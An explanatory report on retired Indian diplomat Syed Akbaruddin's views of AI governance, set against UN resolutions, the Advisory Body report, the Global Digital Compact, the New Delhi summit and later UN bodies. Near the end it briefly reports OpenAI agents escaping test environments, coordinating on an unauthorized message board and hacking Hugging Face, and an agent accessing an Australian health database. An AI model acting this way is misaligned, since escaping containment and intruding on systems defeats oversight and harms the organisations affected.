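# Syed Akbaruddin on the United Nations and the governance of AI

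## Akbaruddin and the UN decisions on AI of 2024

Syed Akbaruddin is a retired Indian diplomat who was India's ambassador to the United Nations from January 2016 to April 2020. He now writes newspaper columns on diplomacy, including how governments should deal with artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. The UN's present work on AI builds on steps it took in 2024. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have one vote each, adopted two resolutions on AI that year. In September, an expert group convened by the Secretary-General published its final report, and member states agreed on a Global Digital Compact with a chapter on AI. Akbaruddin had retired by then, and he writes about the UN and AI as an observer.

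### Akbaruddin's career

Akbaruddin joined the Indian Foreign Service in 1985. According to the Reserve Bank of India's profile, *Shri Syed Akbaruddin*, he was a first secretary at India's UN mission in the late 1990s, worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna from 2006 to 2011, and was the foreign ministry's spokesman from 2012 to 2015. Sources disagree about his role in Vienna. The University of Hyderabad, where he studied, calls him India's representative to the IAEA, but the Reserve Bank lists him as agency staff, as head of external relations and policy coordination and later as special assistant to the Director General. According to a biography from his time as ambassador, on the page for the Watson Institute's *Is India doing enough at the United Nations in the New Century* (2016), he spent four years there "on deputation", meaning on loan from his government.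 That fits a staff post better than an envoy's, so he probably worked for the IAEA and not for India's delegation.

He became dean of the Kautilya School of Public Policy in Hyderabad in June 2021, and in August 2026 began a four-year term as a part-time director on the Reserve Bank's central board. The bank's profile calls him the school's "founding Dean," which could describe either a current or a former dean.

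Akbaruddin's job at the IAEA in Vienna is the most directly relevant to AI. The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and people who want a strong international AI agency often cite it as the model. His membership in 1997–98 of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines UN spending, is relevant in a less obvious way. The committee would have to review any new UN body for AI that draws on the regular budget.

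### What a General Assembly resolution can do

The Assembly usually takes up a new technology when one or more governments circulate a draft resolution. The sponsors negotiate the wording with other delegations and collect co-sponsors. If nobody asks for a vote, the Assembly's president declares the text adopted, and diplomats call the result consensus, meaning that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote. Governments can still distance themselves from parts of the text in a statement for the record. Since a single delegation can insist on a vote, sponsors who want consensus have a strong reason to settle for wording that everyone can tolerate.

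Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, however many of them support a resolution, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. Companies are not UN members, and a resolution affects them only if a national government writes its content into domestic law or a contract. Treaties and Security Council decisions are stronger instruments. Treaties bind the states that ratify them, and the Security Council can bind all states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. These include the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based.

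The Assembly does have authority inside the UN, where it can create bodies, order reports from the Secretary-General and approve budgets. When reading the 2024 texts, it therefore helps to distinguish passages where the Assembly encourages governments to act from those where it instructs the UN.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote on March 21, 2024. The United States led the drafting. Its representative told the Assembly that Washington had consulted more than 120 countries on the text, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 other states were backing it by the day of adoption. The initial draft had 55 sponsors. India and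 China were not among them, though states could still join later.

The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers only non-military AI. Much of it concerns development. The Assembly called on states to help poorer countries with infrastructure, skills, financing and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms," which leaves the owner of the technology free to refuse. The rest is a long list of safeguards for governments to promote, including testing for risks before deployment, channels for users and third parties to report faults and misuse, and labels or watermarks on AI-generated content where feasible. In its firmest language, the Assembly called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it did not name any such systems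 or assign anyone to identify them.

China's resolution, 78/311, followed on July 1, again without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is narrower in subject than the American resolution. Capacity-building means helping countries that lack the computing power, data, skills or institutions to use and govern AI. The Assembly encouraged richer states to offer training, joint laboratories and technical assistance. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles developing countries face at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, and to do so "within existing resources," which in UN usage means without extra money. The resolution does not include the American text's list of safeguards or its call to stop using systems that violate human rights.

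The political divide is clearer in the lists of first sponsors than in the wording. China's draft opened with 28 names, among them Cuba, Iran, Pakistan, Venezuela and many African states, but no Western government. Only four countries were on both opening lists: Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia. By adoption, China's resolution had over 140 sponsors and American support, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American resolution as the more general of the two and thanked Washington for its role. He also attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. That dispute makes the Chinese text's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI somewhat more pointed, although the American resolution contains nearly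 the same words. Both governments could support both texts because neither covered export controls, investment rules or anything else they were fighting over.

### The Advisory Body and its report

Secretary-General António Guterres had meanwhile set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked for twelve months from October 26, 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, picked from over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's page on *Governing AI for Humanity*. They served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalization and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and, like Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador. The final report came out in September 2024 as a "majority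 consensus," so individual members did not have to endorse every point.

The case for UN involvement in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) rests heavily on a count of who takes part elsewhere. The members looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention;
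- ministerial statements from the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI;
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them, and 118 countries were party to none. Of the 118, 48 were in Africa and 44 were in the Asia-Pacific group, while every state in the Western group had joined at least one. India, as a G20 member, is not among the 118.

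The figure partly reflects which initiatives were sampled. The G7 and G20 have closed memberships, so most countries could never have joined them, and the count leaves out participation through the European Union or the African Union. It also omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two Assembly resolutions because they are UN texts. The count does show that most of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) had no seat where governments were writing the early rules.

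The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. The first was an international scientific panel of independent experts, who would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses for development, and special reports when new dangers appeared. The members modeled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments inform climate negotiations. They also wanted a twice-yearly policy dialogue in which governments, companies and civil society would compare their approaches and could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. A standards exchange would keep a register of technical definitions, because the organizations that write AI standards do not agree on what words such as "fairness" and "safety" mean.

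Three more proposals dealt with resources. A capacity development network would link training centers around the world and give researchers access to computing power and data. A global fund would collect money and donated services from governments and companies. The members set modest goals for the fund. They did not promise access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to get, and gave as one example small models that could train farmers in their own languages. A global AI data framework would set common terms for training data, including where it came from and how people could share it across borders. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support all of this.

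The members did not propose an international AI agency, although their terms of reference had invited detailed recommendations on one. Nobody in their consultations had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and member states had little interest in an expensive new organization. They also thought the IAEA was a poor model for AI. Under the IAEA, states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they will not use it to build weapons. Inspectors can check that states comply because nuclear work depends on specific materials, largely under state control, and because weapons programs are expensive and hard to hide. AI is spread across private industry, and turning it into a weapon can be cheap and hard to detect.

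They did list developments that might justify an agency, including AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that investigators cannot trace to any person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence." They conceded that a response might come too late if governments waited for such a threat to appear, and offered the scientific panel and the policy dialogue as an early warning. This warning is the weakest part of the design because it would depend on what companies and governments chose to disclose. The panel would have no power to demand information from AI companies, and incident reports would be voluntary.

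### The Global Digital Compact

Diplomats were negotiating the Compact while the Advisory Body was still working. In *Global Digital Compact* (2024), Digital Watch published a draft dated May 2024, four months before the Advisory Body's final report. The experts had issued an interim report in December 2023, and ideas moved between the two processes, so a match between the documents does not prove that governments followed the experts' advice. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the hardest arguments were over two other issues, cross-border data flows and military uses of technology.

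In the chapter on AI, member states endorsed a "risk-based" approach to governance with full representation for developing countries, and promised to promote transparency and human oversight. They then made a handful of specific commitments. Set against the seven recommendations, the result looks like this:

| Advisory Body's recommendation | What states agreed in the Compact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
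| Scientific panel | Establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN | Taken up |
| Twice-yearly policy dialogue | Start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings | Taken up, with no fixed frequency |
| Standards exchange | Call on standards bodies to work together on compatible AI standards | Exchange dropped |
| Capacity development network | Form partnerships and use existing UN programs | Network dropped, aim kept |
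| Global fund for AI | Ask the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing | Deferred |
| Global AI data framework | Ask a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance in general | Replaced by broader talks |
| AI office in the Secretariat | Ask the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital issues, built on his technology envoy's | Broadened and deferred |

States accepted two proposals, one for experts to write reports and one for governments to hold talks. Wherever a recommendation called for new money or a new operating institution, they asked for further study or relied on what the UN already had.

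The Compact was an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on peace, development and UN reform, which nearly lost its consensus at the Summit of the Future in New York on September 22. ABC News reported in *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* that Guterres arrived with three speeches, for adoption, rejection or an unclear outcome. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed a late amendment to the Pact about UN intervention in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction and duplication of effort between UN bodies. The amendment concerned AI only indirectly.

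The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, responded with a motion to take no action on the amendment, which would keep it from coming to a vote. The motion passed by 143 to 7 with 15 abstentions, according to the UN's *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

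Guterres called the result the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI, as Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport reported in *Summit of the Future Highlights* (2024). It was universal in the procedural sense that no state insisted on a vote on the Pact itself. But Vershinin had warned that Russia would distance itself from the consensus if its amendment failed, and DW reported that it did so. Russia had presented the amendment as a defense of the Global South, but the African group, a bloc of 54 countries from the Global South, organized the amendment's defeat.

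At that point, states had promised to create the two new AI bodies but had not settled who would sit on the panel, how it would choose its subjects or how often the dialogue would meet. They left these questions to a further negotiation, which concluded in August 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of both bodies.

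## What Akbaruddin argued the UN can and cannot do

Akbaruddin's public record on AI is short. As ambassador, he raised the subject in an October 2017 speech to the General Assembly, asking whether the reforms then under discussion would prepare the UN for new technologies. After retiring, he wrote a column in the Indian daily The Hindu about the AI summit that India was due to host in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. No article by him on the 2024 resolutions, the Advisory Body's report or the Global Digital Compact has turned up. The best evidence of his views on the UN's role in AI is therefore the speech and, less directly, the column, which is mainly about India and the summit.

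The UN's official record contains the full speech. For the column, a university library's catalog entry for *India can reframe the Artificial Intelligence debate* (2025) confirms the author, the date (July 21, 2025) and the page. This report takes the column's contents from summaries by companies that coach candidates for India's civil service exams, mainly Vajiram IAS's *India Can Reframe the Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2025) and SuperKalam's page of the same name. The two summaries agree on the main proposals, but the wording is theirs, so a single phrase is weak evidence of what Akbaruddin wrote.

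Another article in The Hindu would fit the subject better, but nothing connects it to Akbaruddin. It appeared on September 4, 2024, less than three weeks before the Summit of the Future, and urged India to press the interests of the Global South in the talks on the Compact. Civilsdaily's *A discourse on AI governance that India must shape* (2024) summarizes the article but names no author.

### The 2017 speech

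On October 3, 2017, the Assembly debated Guterres's first annual report on the UN's work. Guterres wanted to reform the UN's development system, its internal management and its peace and security offices. According to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *28th plenary meeting* (2017), Akbaruddin supported much of this. He welcomed a new counter-terrorism office, a push for more women in senior posts and more authority for managers in the field. But he doubted whether "the breadth of suggestions for reform matches the depth of the challenges."

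He argued that technology was creating possibilities faster than governments were learning to deal with them together, and that the gap was growing in many areas. He asked whether anyone could honestly say the reforms would make the UN "fit for purpose" to address the pace of change in AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), directed-energy systems such as lasers, and 3D printing. He also raised concerns about areas that no state controls but all states rely on. More than 22,000 man-made objects were orbiting the Earth, and he doubted that the UN could assess what they meant for ordinary people. In cyberspace, he said, governments were still out of their depth "in multilateral terms."

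He ended by warning that if states waited for "dramatic crises" to force them to act, the UN would lose relevance and international cooperation in general would lose legitimacy. He did not think that "minor stabs at modest reform at the margins" could repair an order built after the Second World War. He wanted states to act early but proposed no new body, treaty or budget for doing so.

AI was a small part of the speech, and Akbaruddin did not say what worried him about it. Jamaica's ambassador, Courtenay Rattray, also mentioned AI in the debate, together with cybersecurity and the harmful use of outer space. The United Nations press summary quoted Akbaruddin's phrase "fit for purpose" but left out AI. The news agency IANS gave the technologies more prominence in Louis (2017), *UN reforms inadequate for challenges world faces*, which reported that Akbaruddin had told the Assembly the reforms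 were not adequate. That fairly reflects his tone, but he had put the point about AI as a question.

He had been blunter in the same annual debate a year earlier, in October 2016. He listed technologies and cyber-attacks among the things that had gone global and called the UN's response mechanisms "inadequate," according to the text from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN. His examples concerned peace and security, beginning with the Security Council. He closed by describing the UN as "an organization that is ailing in many ways" (Akbaruddin, 2016).

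Akbaruddin gave both speeches as an ambassador, so they stated India's position. India had its own reason to call the UN outdated, since it has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council. The speeches show what Akbaruddin was prepared to argue in public while in office, but the column, which he wrote as a private citizen, is better evidence of what he believed.

### The proposals of 2025

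By July 2025 the AI summits had run into trouble. At the Paris meeting that February, the United States and the United Kingdom rejected the final text while China accepted it. According to Vajiram IAS's summary of the column, Akbaruddin worried that AI governance would split into competing spheres of influence. He thought India could act as a bridge because it has credibility with several blocs. In his account, the United States feared overregulation, Europe wanted strict laws, China favored state control, and most other countries wanted something in between. He expected India to soften the effects of the rivalry between the United States and China by keeping the summit's agenda broad, but not to end the rivalry.

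Akbaruddin also objected that nearly half of humanity, mostly in the Global South, had no part in the leaders' discussions at the first summit. The Advisory Body had made much the same complaint, but its members wanted new institutions at the UN, while Akbaruddin's column was about making a summit work better.

He first proposed a way to hold delegations accountable. Each would make one clear, measurable pledge for the year after the summit, and a public scoreboard would show whether it had kept that pledge. A government might promise to cut the energy use of its data centers or to offer AI-based lessons in rural areas. Companies might take part too, since SuperKalam gives energy savings by technology firms as an example. Akbaruddin was inspired by India's digital services, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the Unified Payments Interface, which reach people well beyond the wealthy.

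Under this scheme, a government that breaks its pledge faces only embarrassment. The Paris Agreement on climate change works in a similar way, since governments set their own targets and report on their progress. Both arrangements are weak because a government can pick an easy target. The scheme also needs someone everyone trusts to track the pledges. Each summit has a new host, so a different host would have to check the pledges made in New Delhi. The UN's permanent staff could track them better than a rotating host could, but Akbaruddin does not propose this in either summary.

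His second idea was an "AI for Billions Fund," financed by development banks and Gulf investors. It would pay for fellowships, datasets in local languages and cloud credits, which are prepaid time on a cloud company's computers. Credits spare a university or startup the cost of buying chips, but they run out and leave the user dependent on the company that supplied them. The fellowships and datasets would probably last longer. India would also run a competition to build AI models for 50 "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from.

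Akbaruddin's fund could avoid the delay that the Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund faced, because the backers of his fund would not need the Assembly's consent. They would also decide who received the money, so poor countries would have no say unless the backers chose to give them one.

The third proposal was for India to lead a Global AI Safety Collaborative, which would standardize incident logs, safety benchmarks and the scripts for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to see how it fails. Many governments had set up AI safety institutes, but they had no common checklist. If testers in London and Nairobi ran the same script, their governments could compare the results. An open toolkit would let countries without an institute run the tests too, although a developer that can read a test in advance can also train its model to pass it. This work depends much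 more on engineers and access to models than on a vote of 193 states, which is a good reason to start it outside the UN.

The most demanding proposal was a code of conduct for companies at the frontier, the developers of the most advanced models. It would build on the voluntary pledge from the Seoul summit, and it had three parts:

- **Computing power.** Developers would disclose their computing resources above a set threshold. Governments would then know which companies were working at the largest scale, though not how dangerous any particular model was.
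- **Outside tests.** Developers would publish the results of external red-teaming within 90 days. Much would depend on when the clock started. If it started at release, the public could be using a model for three months before learning what the testers had found.
- **An accident hotline.** Developers would have a channel for reporting failures, so that a problem at one company could serve as a warning to others.

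Vajiram IAS calls the code "voluntary yet enforceable," which sounds contradictory. It could mean that companies are free not to sign but face a penalty if they sign and then break the terms, as with a contract. The General Assembly could not impose that penalty, and India could impose it only on companies that do business under its laws. For most of the largest developers, the United States or China would have to impose it.

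### What this implies about the UN

Of the claims about the UN's limits, Akbaruddin's texts best support the claim that it does not keep pace with technology. He argued in 2017 that cooperation between governments was falling behind, that modest reforms would not close the gap, and that waiting for a crisis would make things worse. The 2025 proposals fit this argument quite well, because governments and companies could begin most of them within a year, without a treaty or a new UN body, and could use incident logs and a hotline to learn from small accidents before a large one happens.

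It is much less clear whether he thinks the UN is unable to enforce rules on AI or bind the leading AI powers. He did not say so in the speech, and the summaries of the column do not discuss the UN. He may have chosen voluntary measures because he doubts binding rules in general, or only because he was writing about a summit, which cannot bind anyone. In Vajiram IAS's paraphrase of the column, India was not aiming to build a world AI authority "overnight" and should not try to. He preferred to connect existing frameworks and share AI capacity with poorer countries. That view concerns India's priorities and timing, and it does not rule out an authority later on. The Advisory Body did not rule one out either.

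Akbaruddin's texts support only a general answer about what the UN can do. He told the Assembly in 2017 that the world's problems had increased the demand for "much closer and more effective multilateralism," and he criticized the reforms for doing too little, which suggests he thought the UN was worth repairing. He did not say that it should convene governments on AI, write norms for them or train their officials. His 2025 column shows he cares about representation for the Global South and capacity-building. The UN has obvious advantages in both, but he looked to the New Delhi summit to deliver them.

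The two texts are somewhat at odds. In 2017 he told the UN that it had to "go beyond piecemeal changes," but in 2025 he recommended a set of fairly small, separate steps. He may have lowered his expectations after the split in Paris, or he may hold a permanent institution to a higher standard than a single meeting. He may also have been expressing his government's ambition in 2017 and his own more pragmatic view in 2025.

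### The New Delhi summit as a test

India held the summit in February 2026, the first in the series to take place in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agenda moved from the extreme risks that dominated Bletchley Park to AI's practical effects. The summit's seven working groups covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and wider access to AI resources. Some of this matches what Akbaruddin had asked for, but officials did not necessarily take it from him, because the government was already consulting the public on an agenda of inclusive growth, development and the environment when he wrote.

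Akbaruddin hoped India could bring the rival camps together, and the summit went further toward that than the Paris meeting had given reason to expect. The final declaration had the support of 89 countries and international organizations, including the United States, China and the European Union, according to *The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group. But the text is non-binding. Civil Society, an Indian magazine, pointed out that it has no enforcement mechanism and that the United States said it "rejects global governance of AI" even as it endorsed the declaration. As with the Assembly resolutions of 2024, Washington and Beijing could both agree because the text required little of them. The summit was also less inclusive than the UN. If 89 is the right count, at least 104 of the UN's 193 member states had not endorsed the declaration.

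Governments endorsed a collective statement and voluntary frameworks instead of Akbaruddin's idea of national pledges with a public scoreboard. As a result, there are no dated promises from individual countries to check a year later. The idea was probably the cheapest of his proposals, which suggests that governments were avoiding accountability more than expense when they didn't adopt it.

The summit attracted a lot of money, but mostly not the kind Akbaruddin had in mind. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment at his closing briefing, as recorded in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026*. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, lists data centers, high-performance computing and chip manufacturing among the projects. Investors expect a return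 on such projects, which a village school in a poor country cannot offer. The closest thing to the AI for Billions Fund in the declaration was a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, which commits governments to that aim without specifying an amount of money. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* describes a shared platform in India that rents out 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, at low rates, with another 20,000 planned. Opening a similar platform to other developing countries would come close to Akbaruddin's cloud credits.

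On safety testing, the declaration included a "Trusted AI Commons," which overlaps at least in purpose with his Safety Collaborative. Participation is voluntary, so no government has to run the same tests as its neighbors. The summit also held a session on how developing economies could act together to shape AI safety and standards, according to Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. He would presumably have welcomed the discussion, but a conference session does not produce common test scripts.

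The widest gap was over the code for frontier developers. On February 19, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft announced voluntary commitments. According to The Asia Group, they would publish anonymized data on how people use AI and improve how they evaluate models across languages and cultures. The language work is close to Akbaruddin's concern for neglected languages, and the usage data could help governments plan. Neither commitment covers the disclosure of computing power, the 90-day deadline for outside test results or the accident hotline that he had wanted in the code. ISAS adds that the summit encouraged firms to be transparent and to invest in safety research, which is weaker than setting a deadline.

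The New Delhi summit did not produce firmer commitments than the UN did in 2024, which weakens Akbaruddin's case for working through a summit. The summit was quicker to organize, and it included companies, which the General Assembly cannot easily do. But governments and companies there were about as reluctant to accept checks on their behavior as governments had been in New York. The UN's slow procedures cannot be the main reason for that reluctance, because the summit did not have to follow them.

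## Where others disagree, and what the UN has done since

The UN now has both of the AI bodies that member states promised in 2024. The General Assembly agreed on their terms in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on August 26, 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on July 6, 2026, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. People dispute whether any of this can affect what governments and AI companies do.

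### Whether non-binding agreements change behavior

Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, make the most hopeful case. Both helped write the Advisory Body's report as its rapporteurs. Bremmer and Schaake (2024), in *AI rare bright spot amid fragmenting world*, treated the Global Digital Compact as proof that global cooperation was still possible. In the full column, which the Taipei Times (2024) also ran, they wrote that the UN's first task was "not to compel governance" but to get governments to agree on how large the opportunities and dangers are. They argued that evidence from the UN's climate panel, the model for the Scientific Panel, had ended serious debate over whether to act on climate change. They expected AI to be easier than climate because countries can share its benefits, whereas cutting emissions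 has short-term costs.

The climate comparison also weakens their argument. They began the same column by complaining that climate summits had not led to enough action, so by their own account decades of shared evidence settled the need to act but did not get governments to do enough. Their point about shared benefits applies better to useful tools than to safety, because a company that delays a model for testing loses out while its competitors gain.

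Others want binding law. On September 22, 2026, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told the Assembly that a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged states to move faster toward a UN convention on AI, according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). A convention could reach companies through the governments that ratified it. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue that researchers have already documented many of AI's harms, so mandatory disclosure and "enforceable red lines" are needed more than another place to discuss them. They also suggest that the UN give regulators practical tools such as procurement standards. That may be their most realistic idea, since a government can refuse to buy a product without waiting for a treaty.

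Treaties are slow, though. According to the United Nations, Guterres called in September 2025 for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In November 2026 he was still asking states to start negotiating one. Binding laws can also be delayed after they pass. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the European Union had postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

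Incident reporting is a fair test of what the non-binding texts have achieved, because the Assembly's first AI resolution, in March 2024, encouraged channels for reporting faults and misuse. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Scientific Panel described the episode in a briefing paper, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes. On September 23 Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four asked for common international arrangements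 for reporting or disclosing AI incidents. Their request suggests that the 2024 texts had not produced such arrangements.

One encouraging case began outside the UN. Tanner and colleagues write that the public reporting rules in California's law SB 53 draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. That report came out of the process the British government started at Bletchley Park. A scientific assessment with no legal force therefore helped shape a law that companies must obey, which is roughly what Bremmer and Schaake hope the Scientific Panel will achieve. The panel's first report is only five months old, so it is too early to say that the panel has failed to do the same.

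The UN has had more influence on what governments say than on what they do. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the organization a leading force in AI governance and list its frameworks and new bodies. They cite, for example, a 2021 report in which the UN's human rights office called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Very similar wording appeared in the American-led resolution of 2024. Evidence that a government had switched off a system because of that wording would be a much more persuasive sign of the UN's influence.

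### Whether the UN can matter without the leading AI powers

The Scientific Panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If neither country accepted a UN rule on training advanced models, the rule would not apply to about 90% of that computing power.

The American position hardened over 2025 and 2026. Washington let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, though it was willing to stand alone. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized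 control and global governance of AI," as Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel in February 2026, the United States objected to the panel's creation and asked for a recorded vote, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. It lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. America's European and Asian allies voted in favor, as did Russia and China, the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports. But 72 member states are missing from the tally, so the vote is better evidence of American isolation than of general enthusiasm for the panel.

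About a week later, Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In July, Washington sent a working-level official to the Geneva meeting, which more than 60 ministers attended. Tanner and colleagues record that the official, White House adviser Katie Strickland, spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth, so Aneja and Gupta overstate the case when they write of the "absence" of the United States. In September, President Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control AI, and Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

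American officials argue that central control would slow the spread of a technology that can make countries richer. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that governments should approach AI through opportunity and not restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The United States does cooperate on AI, with partners and on subjects that it chooses. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the time of the summit, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI and growth. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Helberg also saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on some security threats.

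China publicly takes the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, and he criticized exclusive "small circles" that force countries to pick sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). In the same speech he promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai after 29 countries agreed in July to establish it. At a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize without naming the speakers, participants noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more about optics than commitments. It gives Beijing a forum of its own, though China could say that it adds to the UN's work. China also gives up little by supporting the UN as long as Washington opposes anything binding.

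The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the US Treasury secretary said they had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). By October the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, was describing a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. The speakers at the Security Council had asked for something similar that all countries could use.

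J.P. Singh, in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, thinks the rest of the world can make progress on governing AI without the two powers, by comparing experience and building shared institutions and standards. He has a good point about how AI is used, because a government can set rules for AI in its own schools, courts and hospitals wherever the model comes from. It has much less control over what happens when developers train and test models abroad. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish such an intrusion under its own law, but preventing another depends mainly on how an American company contains its systems.

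### The UN compared with summits and small groups

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke argues in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that the UN is the only place where every country can help shape the rules. Many developing countries have spent years trying to change tax and debt arrangements that others designed, and they want to avoid repeating that with AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, likewise told the Assembly in September that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape."

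Oweke also thinks the Global Dialogue is more likely than the AI summits to lead to something durable. Its conclusions will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which he expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then decide to negotiate formal outcomes at the Dialogue or begin work on a treaty. They could also close both AI bodies.

Attendance in Geneva was high. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The results were thin. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September with four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

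- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Probably no government would object to any of these. Before the meeting, IT-Online reported, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment," a reference to the city where the founding states signed the UN Charter. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Dialogue gets its legitimacy from including everyone, but that including everyone also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum.

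The UN is also slow. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* traces many of the UN's procedures to "an era of telegrams." The first Dialogue took place 21 months after the Compact promised it. The Scientific Panel estimates that the length or difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times in those 21 months.

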